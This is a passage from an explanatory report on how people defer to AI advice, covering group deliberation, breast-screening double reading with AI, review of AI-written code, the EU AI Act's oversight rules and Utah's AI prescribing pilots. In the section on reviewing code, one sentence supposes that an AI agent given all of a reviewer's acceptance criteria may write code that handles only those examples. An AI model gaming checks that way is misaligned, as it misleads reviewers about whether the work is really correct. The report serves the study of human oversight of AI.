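Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the advisers were more likely to be right when they all agreed. Some participants said they treated the advice as a vote, and others said repeated opinions felt like pressure. With five advisers, one dissenter did not reliably help people keep correct answers. People kept a larger share on the income and dating tasks but a slightly smaller share on the reoffending task, and none of these differences was significant. Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some panels human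 faces, names and a conversational style, which didn't significantly change how much people relied on those panels.

Their participants worked alone, but a similar problem could arise in a classroom. If four students each ask the same chatbot and bring back the same answer, they may seem to agree independently, although they have only one source. A teacher who wants an informative discussion should ask students what they thought before they used the chatbot.

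### A group that dropped its objections

People can also drop their objections to avoid conflict. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked eight small groups and 12 individuals whether Austria's employment agency should use an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. Participants were judging the system, not deciding whether to accept its advice. They could consult 36 short explanations of how it worked.

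One group consisted of four retired volunteers from a civil society organisation. Three had voted against the algorithm before the discussion, but the group voted for it afterwards. One of the three said they hadn't changed position and only wanted the group to reach a solution. Another said, "I say 'yes' but I'm leaning towards 'no'." The group had paid little attention to how the algorithm weighed people's characteristics, and one member had argued that AI was coming whether they liked it or not.

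In another group, three people changed their votes from yes to no. One of them had looked at the weightings and objected that the algorithm favoured men and counted caring duties only for women. The others could check this objection against the explanations. Both groups had the same number of changed votes, so a teacher who counts how many students change their minds after a discussion can't tell whether they were persuaded or gave in.

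Schmude and colleagues hesitate to call the volunteers' decision groupthink, which means putting agreement ahead of critically examining the options, because the members didn't pretend to be unanimous. They also found that people working alone did better than most groups on questions about how the algorithm worked. Individuals often calculated a job-seeker's exact score, while every group settled for an educated guess. Discussion gave people other points of view but seems to have made them less likely to do tedious checking.

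### When a group is likely to help

Researchers and teachers often recommend four precautions for groups: members make their first judgements privately, members have different information, someone argues against the AI, and the senior member doesn't speak first. The evidence for these precautions is uneven.

Recording private judgements makes sense because it preserves disagreements that might vanish once everyone has seen the AI's answer. The puzzle teams and the pairs planning routes did this, and the groups judging defendants did not. But none of these experiments compared groups that recorded private answers with groups that didn't, and the tasks were very different, so the results don't show whether private answers are why the AI misled the puzzle teams less than individuals. The retired volunteers had also cast individual votes before their discussion, and three of them still went along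 with a decision they had first opposed. Researchers could isolate the effect by repeating the experiment on judging defendants and having half the groups write down private predictions before seeing the AI's.

The case for giving group members different information rests mostly on research on combining independent opinions, whose errors tend to cancel out. In the experiments on defendants, puzzles and routes, all the members of a group saw the same material. Chiang and colleagues did look at differences of opinion within groups, for example about whether a more serious charge makes reoffending more likely. The 13 most diverse groups agreed with the AI on 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the others. The diverse groups weren't significantly more accurate, though, and their members still had the same facts. A teacher could test the idea by giving each student in a group a different source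 to read before they all look at the chatbot's answer.

Researchers have tried assigning a critic with AI present. Schmude and colleagues cite earlier work in which assigning someone to argue the opposing view improved deliberation, and they suggest that the volunteers lacked such a role. But better deliberation doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. The results on film reviews and AI panels suggest that a critic who objects to everything would make a group reject right answers along with wrong ones. If an AI is right on 95 of 100 cases, a critic who talks the group out of one right answer in 20 loses about five, and has to catch all five of the AI's errors to make up for them. It would probably be better to ask the critic to find a specific claim that the others can check, and to accept the AI's answer if there isn't one.

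The advice about senior members is inferred from groups without AI, such as the students in peer instruction who deferred to a confident partner. The experiments described here can't test it, because their groups had no boss. The people judging defendants knew each other only by animal avatars, the pairs planning routes were strangers, and the puzzle teams were fellow students. The risk may be greater with AI, because a head of department who has already asked a chatbot can present its answer as her own. Her colleagues would then defer to the AI without knowing it was involved. Collecting everyone's answers in writing before she speaks would at least show whether anyone had disagreed.

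## Breast screening, where independent reading is routine

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists judge each mammogram, or breast X-ray, privately before any discussion. If either finds it suspicious, a meeting or a third reader decides what to do. This practice, called double reading, began long before AI could read an X-ray. Several countries have now added AI to it and counted the cancers found.

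### One mammogram, two readers

Suppose a 58-year-old woman in Germany has a screening mammogram. One radiologist notices a cluster of white specks and marks the mammogram as suspicious. Another, who hasn't seen that verdict, thinks it is normal. Because they disagree, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference and look again. If the group is still suspicious, it recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. If both readers had thought the mammogram was normal, nobody would have discussed it.

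*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 German sites, some screened with AI and some without. For every 1,000 women, radiologists discussed about 118 in a consensus conference and recalled 42, of whom 6 had cancer. So the conference mostly clears women whom at least one reader had doubts about, and it can't catch a cancer that both readers missed. Finding extra cancers depends on having a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

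The two readings aren't always independent. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment and could defer to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### Where AI can enter

In the German example, an AI could mark the white specks while the radiologists are reading. It could instead show nothing until a radiologist has called the examination normal, then prompt another look at the specks. Or it could replace one of the two radiologists, with a conference whenever the AI or the remaining radiologist flags the examination as suspicious.

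Consulting software after a first reading has been tried before, with poor results. Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software that many American clinics adopted, was meant to work as a "second reader". Radiologists were supposed to finish their own reading, then turn on the software's marks and look again at the marked places. Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues in which detection of invasive cancers did not rise after CAD arrived. Detection of in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and may never do harm, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, but the rise was not statistically significant. CAD also increased false alarms and costs.

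There is little good evidence on how consistently radiologists followed the required order. Comparing clinics' results before and after they installed CAD can't show whether readers turned the marks on early. If CAD didn't help, the software's marks may have been too poor, or some radiologists may have skipped the independent reading meant to protect them.

### Wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on deference in this field, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggested ratings from a simulated AI that they believed was real. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

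| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11 people) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced group averaged over 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), so experience reduced the problem but didn't remove it. We can't attribute the whole drop to the AI, because the table compares different mammograms and doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 without any suggestion. Sánchez adds that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

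Sánchez also describes a smaller study with the missing comparison, in which ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without an AI's marks. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as reassurance. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may be different in a clinic.

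Neither experiment included a discussion that might have caught the mistakes. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) included one in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Three radiologists shared the double reading of 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, and pairs of them discussed every examination that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later, they repeated the whole process with an AI's scores and marks on the screen.

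| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer identified (of 379) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) | 261 (69%) |
| Healthy women cleared (of 379) | 255 (67%) | 326 (86%) | 364 (96%) |

The AI moved the radiologists towards its own balance between missed cancers and false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists had become unusually suspicious in the first session because they gradually noticed how common cancer was in this set. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer. With the AI's help, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found. Some of these changes may have come from reading the images a second time.

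Discussion did not recover the cancers that readers missed with AI. At least one reader flagged 318 of the cancers without AI and 295 with it, and the discussion groups then dismissed 11 of them in each session. With AI, the groups cleared 15 women, most of whom had cancer. That wouldn't happen in ordinary screening, where most of the women discussed are healthy. But the study illustrates a weakness in discussing only flagged examinations, because the group never discusses a cancer if the AI leads both readers to miss it. The groups could also see the AI's scores, so they weren't an independent check on it.

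### Residents who read first

Recording a first assessment preserves a reader's original view, but the reader may still abandon it for a poor reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) studied ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. The residents rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw their ratings again alongside the AI's output and could revise them. The researchers asked them to explain their changes.

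They changed 216 of 2,230 ratings (9.7%). For another 325, they kept the rating but changed their confidence in it. They had to choose one of three reasons for each change.

| Reason given | Changed the rating | Changed only their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 37% | 6% |
| Trusted the AI over their first judgement | 32% | 83% |
| Other or unclear | 31% | 11% |

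Few experiments come this close to measuring deference itself. In about a third of the changed ratings, residents deferred to the AI simply because they trusted it more, even though they had all answered first. The 83% is harder to interpret because these residents kept their first judgement, so they can't have replaced it with the AI's. Many may have picked that reason because it was the closest way to say that the AI agreed with them.

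The residents' confidence rose more clearly than their accuracy. They put their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 81% of their ratings, up from 70%, but the share of ratings that exactly matched the one two experts had agreed on rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Of the changed ratings, 131 moved closer to the experts' and 80 moved further away. The residents did improve on the cases that matter most, giving a suspicious rating to 82% of the breasts the experts found suspicious, up from 72%. Nobody did a second reading without AI, so some of the changes may have come from looking again after four more weeks of training. Agreement with the experts also doesn't prove that a breast has cancer, which would take a biopsy.

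Residents changed 27% of the ratings they had given with a confidence of 2 out of 5, but under 4% of those given with a confidence of 5. This fits the earlier finding that people switch to an AI's answer less often when they are confident in their own.

### Results from Sweden and Germany

The largest studies in working screening services tested AI that gave radiologists some information before they judged an image and some afterwards. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or reading with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists knew the score before they looked at the images. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first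 read the images without the marks. In effect, MASAI used a one-step workflow for judging the risk of cancer and a two-step workflow for locating it.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early, "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on examinations they knew to be low-risk and miss fewer cancers on those they knew to be high-risk.

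PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, kept two human readers for every examination. Before reading, radiologists who used the AI could see a "normal" tag on the examinations it rated least suspicious, more than half of the total. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert then appeared showing where to look, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

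| | MASAI with AI | MASAI without AI | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 37 | 38 |
| AI information before reading | Risk score | None | Some "normal" tags | None |
| AI information after reading | Marks if the score was 8 or more | None | Alert if the reader passed a suspicious case | None |

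The MASAI detection figures come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that pools results from several trials. The recall figures cover the first 80,000 women. MASAI reduced the number of readings by 44%, mainly because most examinations had only one reader. The German radiologists could choose whether to use the AI for each examination. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but their comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

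Radiologists could find more cancers at screening and still miss dangerous ones, so *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cancers in MASAI were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results showed that the AI group did not do substantially worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without breast cancer in both groups.

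So experts can see some of an AI's output early and still do well, at least when the AI is good. But neither study compared early with late access to the same information. They can't show whether the Swedish radiologists would have done better by recording a judgement before seeing the risk score, or whether the German alerts worked because they came after the radiologists had made a judgement.

Both studies do contain evidence on how readily radiologists followed the AI. In MASAI, radiologists often overruled a high score. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI put 490 examinations in its highest-risk category. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the suspicion was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

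In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. They were much more willing to reconsider than the veterinary radiologists, who seldom changed an answer that differed from the AI's. The design of the alert may explain this. It appeared as soon as the radiologist had judged the examination, pointed to a particular place and required a response. Accepting an alert also committed the radiologist to little, because colleagues still had to agree before anyone recalled the woman. Only about half of the accepted alerts led to a recall, and 204 women in this group had cancer. The other radiologist might have flagged some of those cancers anyway. Eisemann and colleagues don't report how many cancers were among the rejected alerts, so underreliance can't be calculated.

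The "normal" tags, however, may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In examinations that the AI classed as normal, radiologists using the AI found about 13 cancers per 100,000, while those working without it, who couldn't see the tag, found 23 per 100,000. Seeing the tag may have made radiologists look less carefully. Those using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on those with neither a tag nor a high-risk classification. But the detection rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups were not randomised. Both groups also sent about 5% of the examinations classed as normal to a conference, so radiologists still raised doubts when they could see the tag.

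Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar favour dividing the work this way, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. One of their proposals is to let an AI clear normal results and pass the rest to a radiologist. This prevents radiologists from deferring to the AI on the cases it clears, but also from correcting its mistakes. The 20 cancers that radiologists found in examinations tagged as normal would have been missed at that screening.

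### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

When AI replaces one of the two readers, the other can still judge the images independently. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested this arrangement. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as an extra reader alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an examination with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The group could then discuss cancers that both radiologists had missed.

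*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a British simulation in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. Reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. But a separate AI judgement isn't necessarily reliable. When the researchers ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset its threshold.

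Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a general version of this procedure, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then:

accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

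The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, accuracy is 72% + 6.4% + 14.4% = 92.8%. The second person judges the 26% of cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

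Berger and colleagues tested the idea by recombining more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets. These covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, but none involved mammograms. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

| | Person with AI advice | Separate judgements and a tiebreaker |
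|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong: final answer right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right: final answer right | 80% | 47% |

People who had AI advice mostly kept their first answer, as the radiologists reading prostate scans did. This helped when the AI was wrong but hurt more when it was right, which was 77% of the time. A tiebreaker had no first answer to keep, so separate judgements produced better results overall, but a larger share of the AI's wrong outputs became the final decision. Overreliance is measured by that share, so it rose even though nobody had deferred to the AI.

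The extra accuracy takes more human work than giving one person an AI adviser, but less than ordinary double reading. In the ten datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker, so each case would take 1.22 to 1.49 human judgements on average, compared with two in double reading. Most screening mammograms are plainly normal, so disagreements might be rarer in breast screening. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for the tiebreaks, where the difficult cases end up.

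In these calculations, the tiebreaker had judged the case without seeing the AI's answer or the first reader's. A radiologist settling a real disagreement may see both answers, along with the AI's marks on the image. To keep the final judgement independent, a screening service would have to hide the answers and marks until the radiologist had recorded a decision.

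## How oversight at work differs from a classroom

Screening services that use double reading already pay for a second reading of every mammogram, so keeping human and AI judgements separate there mostly means rearranging existing work. Most people who check an AI's output at work do so alone. A claims handler or a programmer does it between other tasks, and reaching their own answer first would take extra paid time.

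### The two settings compared

| | Classroom | Checking AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The student learns | Somebody else gets a correct result |
| Time per case | Often 10 to 30 minutes | Often seconds or a few minutes |
| How often the AI errs | The teacher can choose hard tasks or plant errors | Depends on the system, and may be rarely |
| Whether the person can match the AI | Often not yet | Varies with the job, and less likely as AI improves |
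| Feedback on errors | Usually in the same lesson | Late, partial or absent |
| Blame for a mistake | The student may lose a mark | The professional may have to answer for harm to others |
| Who enforces the routine | A teacher in the room | A manager who also wants the work finished |

The most important difference is the purpose of the task, because it determines whether a wrong first attempt is wasted. In Kumar and colleagues' mathematics experiment, people learned more from an explanation if they had already tried the problem. A student who gets a cyclist's average speed wrong may therefore have spent the time well, whereas a pharmacist who corrects a wrong first guess about a drug interaction has mainly taken longer.

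According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), people can catch an AI's errors only if the errors are detectable, the people are capable of detecting them and the available interventions work. It is becoming harder to assume that people are capable. GPT-4 alone outscored the unaided physicians in the diagnosis trial, and a first answer from someone less accurate than the AI is a weak check on it. Students are often less accurate than the AI too, but the lesson is supposed to change that.

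Feedback is also much better in a classroom. In peer instruction, the teacher explains the answer minutes after the vote. In the hospital system described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, only 3.8% of patients whose scans the AI had read came back for another scan within 30 days, so radiologists seldom learned this way whether they or the AI had been right. Even a second scan might not show who had been right. When radiologists had diagnosed a lung clot that the AI hadn't detected, both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

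Responsibility can make people interfere too much. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* summarises research in which people with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone, on tasks from screening baggage to matching faces. It suggests, among other explanations, that the person responsible for a decision feels they need to contribute, because approving whatever the AI produces feels wrong. If so, reasoning before consulting the AI could increase interference by giving that person an opinion to defend.

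### What a first pass catches in 1,000 cases

Suppose a first pass takes 3 minutes per case, or 50 hours for 1,000 cases, and cuts overreliance by 16 percentage points, as the forced designs did for ingredient choice in the meal experiment. The number of errors this catches depends on how many the AI makes.

| Per 1,000 cases | AI wrong in 25% | AI wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 250 | 20 |
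| Extra errors caught | 40 | 3.2 |
| Hours of work per extra error caught | 1.25 | 15.6 |
| Extra right outputs rejected if underreliance rises by 1 point | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Extra right outputs rejected if underreliance rises by 5 points | 37.5 | 49 |

The averages in the meal experiment imply that underreliance rose by roughly five points. Over 1,000 cases with an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, the routine would then catch 40 errors and reject 37.5 correct outputs, for a net gain of 2.5 cases. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, it would catch about 3 errors and reject 49 correct outputs. At that error rate, even a one-point rise in underreliance would make the routine do more harm than good, unless accepting a wrong output is at least three times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

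Missing a cancer is probably far more than three times as bad as calling a healthy woman back for tests, but missing a clumsy sentence in a marketing email probably isn't much worse than rewriting a good one. Rejecting a correct output also does less harm if it only leads to a second look, as in breast screening.

Both the benefit and the added time could be smaller than this. Among the veterinary radiologists, recording findings first cut overreliance by only about four points, which would catch fewer than one extra error in 1,000 cases with the more accurate AI. But it added almost nothing to their average time per X-ray. An organisation would need to measure both for its own staff, because online workers choosing meal substitutes and radiologists examining dogs aren't good guides to how people in an insurance office would behave.

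The routine looks more worthwhile if it covers only selected cases. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of 1,000 cases, and an organisation can pick out 100 cases that contain 12 of the 20 errors. It might select cases where the AI reports low confidence or types of case the AI has handled badly before. A first pass on those 100 cases takes 5 hours and catches 1.9 errors, which is 60% of the benefit of covering every case, in a tenth of the time. If underreliance rises by one point, the reviewer also rejects 0.9 right outputs, slightly fewer than the errors caught. The routine breaks even if underreliance rises by about 2.2 points, compared with 0.3 points when it covers every case.

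This example depends mostly on the selection, which can fail. If an AI is confidently wrong, the error ends up among the 900 cases that nobody thinks about first. The German radiologists found 20 cancers in mammograms that the AI had classed as normal.

Random sampling is useful for estimating how often the AI is wrong, but it catches errors no more efficiently than reviewing everything. A random 100 cases would contain about two errors, and a first pass would catch 0.3 extra errors on average in 5 hours. Even for estimating the error rate, 100 cases is a small sample. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that the sample contains no errors. It would also contain too few wrong outputs to show how often a reviewer accepts them. The organisation could plant errors to measure this, as Swaroop and colleagues did with their probe questions.

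### Whether routines last under a heavy workload

A teacher can watch a class think before it opens a chatbot, but students still skip steps, as the chat logs from Tennessee showed. At work, people have to keep up the routine for months under ordinary deadlines. The experiments on radiologists were too short to test this, but records from working hospitals show how checking can change.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* covers 389 radiologists and more than 117,000 scans from before and after the AI was introduced. The share of AI-detected lung clots that the radiologists rejected fell from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. Each radiologist's monthly scans nearly doubled over the study, from 5.3 to 10.4. The radiologists may have learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or they may have become more inclined to defer to it, and the paper doesn't establish which.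 Patient deaths didn't change noticeably, which is mildly reassuring. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis also held steady, but it includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone looked at the images.

A manager can't tell from agreement rates alone whether a radiologist is examining an AI's findings closely or ignoring them. Some radiologists inspected only 8% of the AI's alerts by moving their cursor over them, while others inspected 45%. Both groups agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time, and those in between agreed 91% of the time.

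Hospitals have long had a similar problem with medicines, which a second nurse often has to check before a patient receives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes a focus group in which nurses admitted deliberately skipping identity checks, which they said were impractical. In *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, staff at one trust disagreed about what the second signature meant. Under the trust's policy, it was supposed to confirm that the right patient was getting the right drug at the right pump settings, but nurses in a focus group thought it confirmed only what was in the bag or syringe. The trust could therefore have had every signature without anyone having double-checked the patient's identity or the pump settings.

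Software can enforce the order of a think-first routine by hiding the AI's output until the reviewer has entered an answer, but it can't make the reviewer think about that answer. A reviewer with 60 cases left at four o'clock can click "no problem found" on each and go straight to the AI's view. An organisation that keeps the first answers can at least look for this by checking whether reviewers spend any time on them and whether they are more accurate than clicking the same button every time.

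### Reviewing text and code that an AI wrote

Classrooms and most experiments use questions with short answers, so people can easily produce their own. At work, an AI often produces a 40-page report or 400 lines of code. A reviewer who wrote her own version first wouldn't need the AI's. Her version also wouldn't help much as a check, because two correct programs for the same job can differ on every line, whereas two different answers to a multiple-choice question can't both be right.

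The amount of AI-written work to review is a further problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked them to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. After ten months, output had nearly doubled, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes.

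| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end. Based on the percentages in the table, reviewers commented on about 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment by the end.

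Approving a change without comment isn't necessarily deference, since a reviewer can read code carefully and find nothing to say. Reviewers also weren't more lenient with AI's code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. Review became thinner overall because there was much more to review.

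The thinner review also did no obvious damage. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Perhaps the automated reviews caught what people would have caught, or perhaps human review hadn't been preventing many serious errors. He and his colleagues warn that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that reversals don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. Nobody knew which changes were wrong, so the study can't measure overreliance. It does suggest that people at this company, who were already skipping the ordinary review, would have been unlikely to follow a think-first step on every change.

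Public software projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 collections of AI-related code. People other than the contributor formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8 points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was already getting less review than most before any detectable use of AI.

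*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI made a change together, open-source projects closed most of these changes without explicit review. Those from people who didn't own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while the reverse was true of changes made without AI. A maintainer may, however, read a change without leaving a record.

A reviewer who can't write her own version can still decide what would count as a good one before she reads the AI's. Suppose an AI agent has written code that lets customers cancel a monthly subscription and get a refund for unused days. Before reading it, she could write acceptance criteria, the conditions the code has to meet. Someone who pays £30 for a 30-day month and cancels after 10 days should get £20 back, and someone who presses the cancel button twice should get only one refund.

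She could also predict which parts of the program the change will touch. If she expects it to alter billing and emails, and it also alters the login page, she can ask why. Or she could list likely faults, such as mishandling a customer in another time zone, and look for those first.

The same approach works for prose. Someone who has to approve an AI's summary of a contract could write down beforehand that it must include when the contract ends, who pays for delays and how much the supplier can owe. She would then look up those three answers in the contract. This takes much less time than writing a summary, and it would catch an omission, which is easy to miss when reading only the summary. A reviewer who had copied "the output isn't rounded" from the instructions would also have known to look for the rounding error that the Michigan students struggled to find.

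None of the experiments on meals, X-rays, diagnoses or essays tested criteria or lists of likely faults, so the case for them rests on reasoning. Predictions have somewhat more support, because predicting a refund of £20 is a small version of the two-step workflow. That workflow had mixed results, but it may work better here because running the code shows whether the prediction was right. Criteria that a computer can check also fit Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, in which easier checking reduces overreliance.

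All these substitutes catch only what the reviewer thought of in advance. If she lists likely faults, she could stop looking once she has worked through the list. And if she gives the AI all her criteria, it may write code that handles only those examples, so she should keep a few to herself. Researchers could plant faults in code and compare reviewers who write criteria first with reviewers who spend the same extra minutes reading. They would need to count the good code that reviewers send back as well as the faults they find.

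### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and policing. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers keep in mind that people may follow the output without thinking or trust it too much, a tendency the law calls automation bias.

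Article 14 doesn't require anyone to reach a judgement before seeing the AI's. Awareness alone is probably a weak protection, since errors planted in ChatGPT's suggestions misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI. A warning on the screen could satisfy the article's wording but have little effect.

The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This resembles double reading, but both people start from the AI's answer. If a camera system matches a passer-by to a photograph of a wanted man, each of them compares two faces that the AI has already matched. Their judgments would be more independent if they had to pick the man out from several similar faces without knowing which one the AI chose. The law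 exempts police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, where requiring two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law published that July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations once had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to support them in learning about it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

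Regulators will find it hard to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover human oversight. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button and a warning about automation bias. But to find out whether the overseers accept wrong outputs, the inspector has to know which outputs are wrong, and a decision about whom to hire or release may have no agreed answer. Planting known errors among the outputs would avoid this problem.

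Research offers only limited help because most work on oversight either has people check outputs in artificial tasks or discusses the subject in general terms, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The studies that In-Mind summarises give reason to worry, but In-Mind concludes that people should stay involved, with better information about when to trust the AI. A law can also require a human for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as giving people someone to appeal to.

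### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules, and in 2026 it used this power to let an AI run by the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews renewals soon after the AI has issued them. In the third, physicians check a random sample. The AI must prove safe in each phase before the next can start.

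A second pilot goes further and lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then review prescriptions daily after the fact for 500 more, then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from approved treatments that go on the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. Loosening review early is sensible here because a mistake is unlikely to do serious harm before somebody notices.

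In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The department refused, arguing that the program was already safe because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That argument assumes the physicians would catch the AI's mistakes, but the experiments on deference give reason to doubt that they would.

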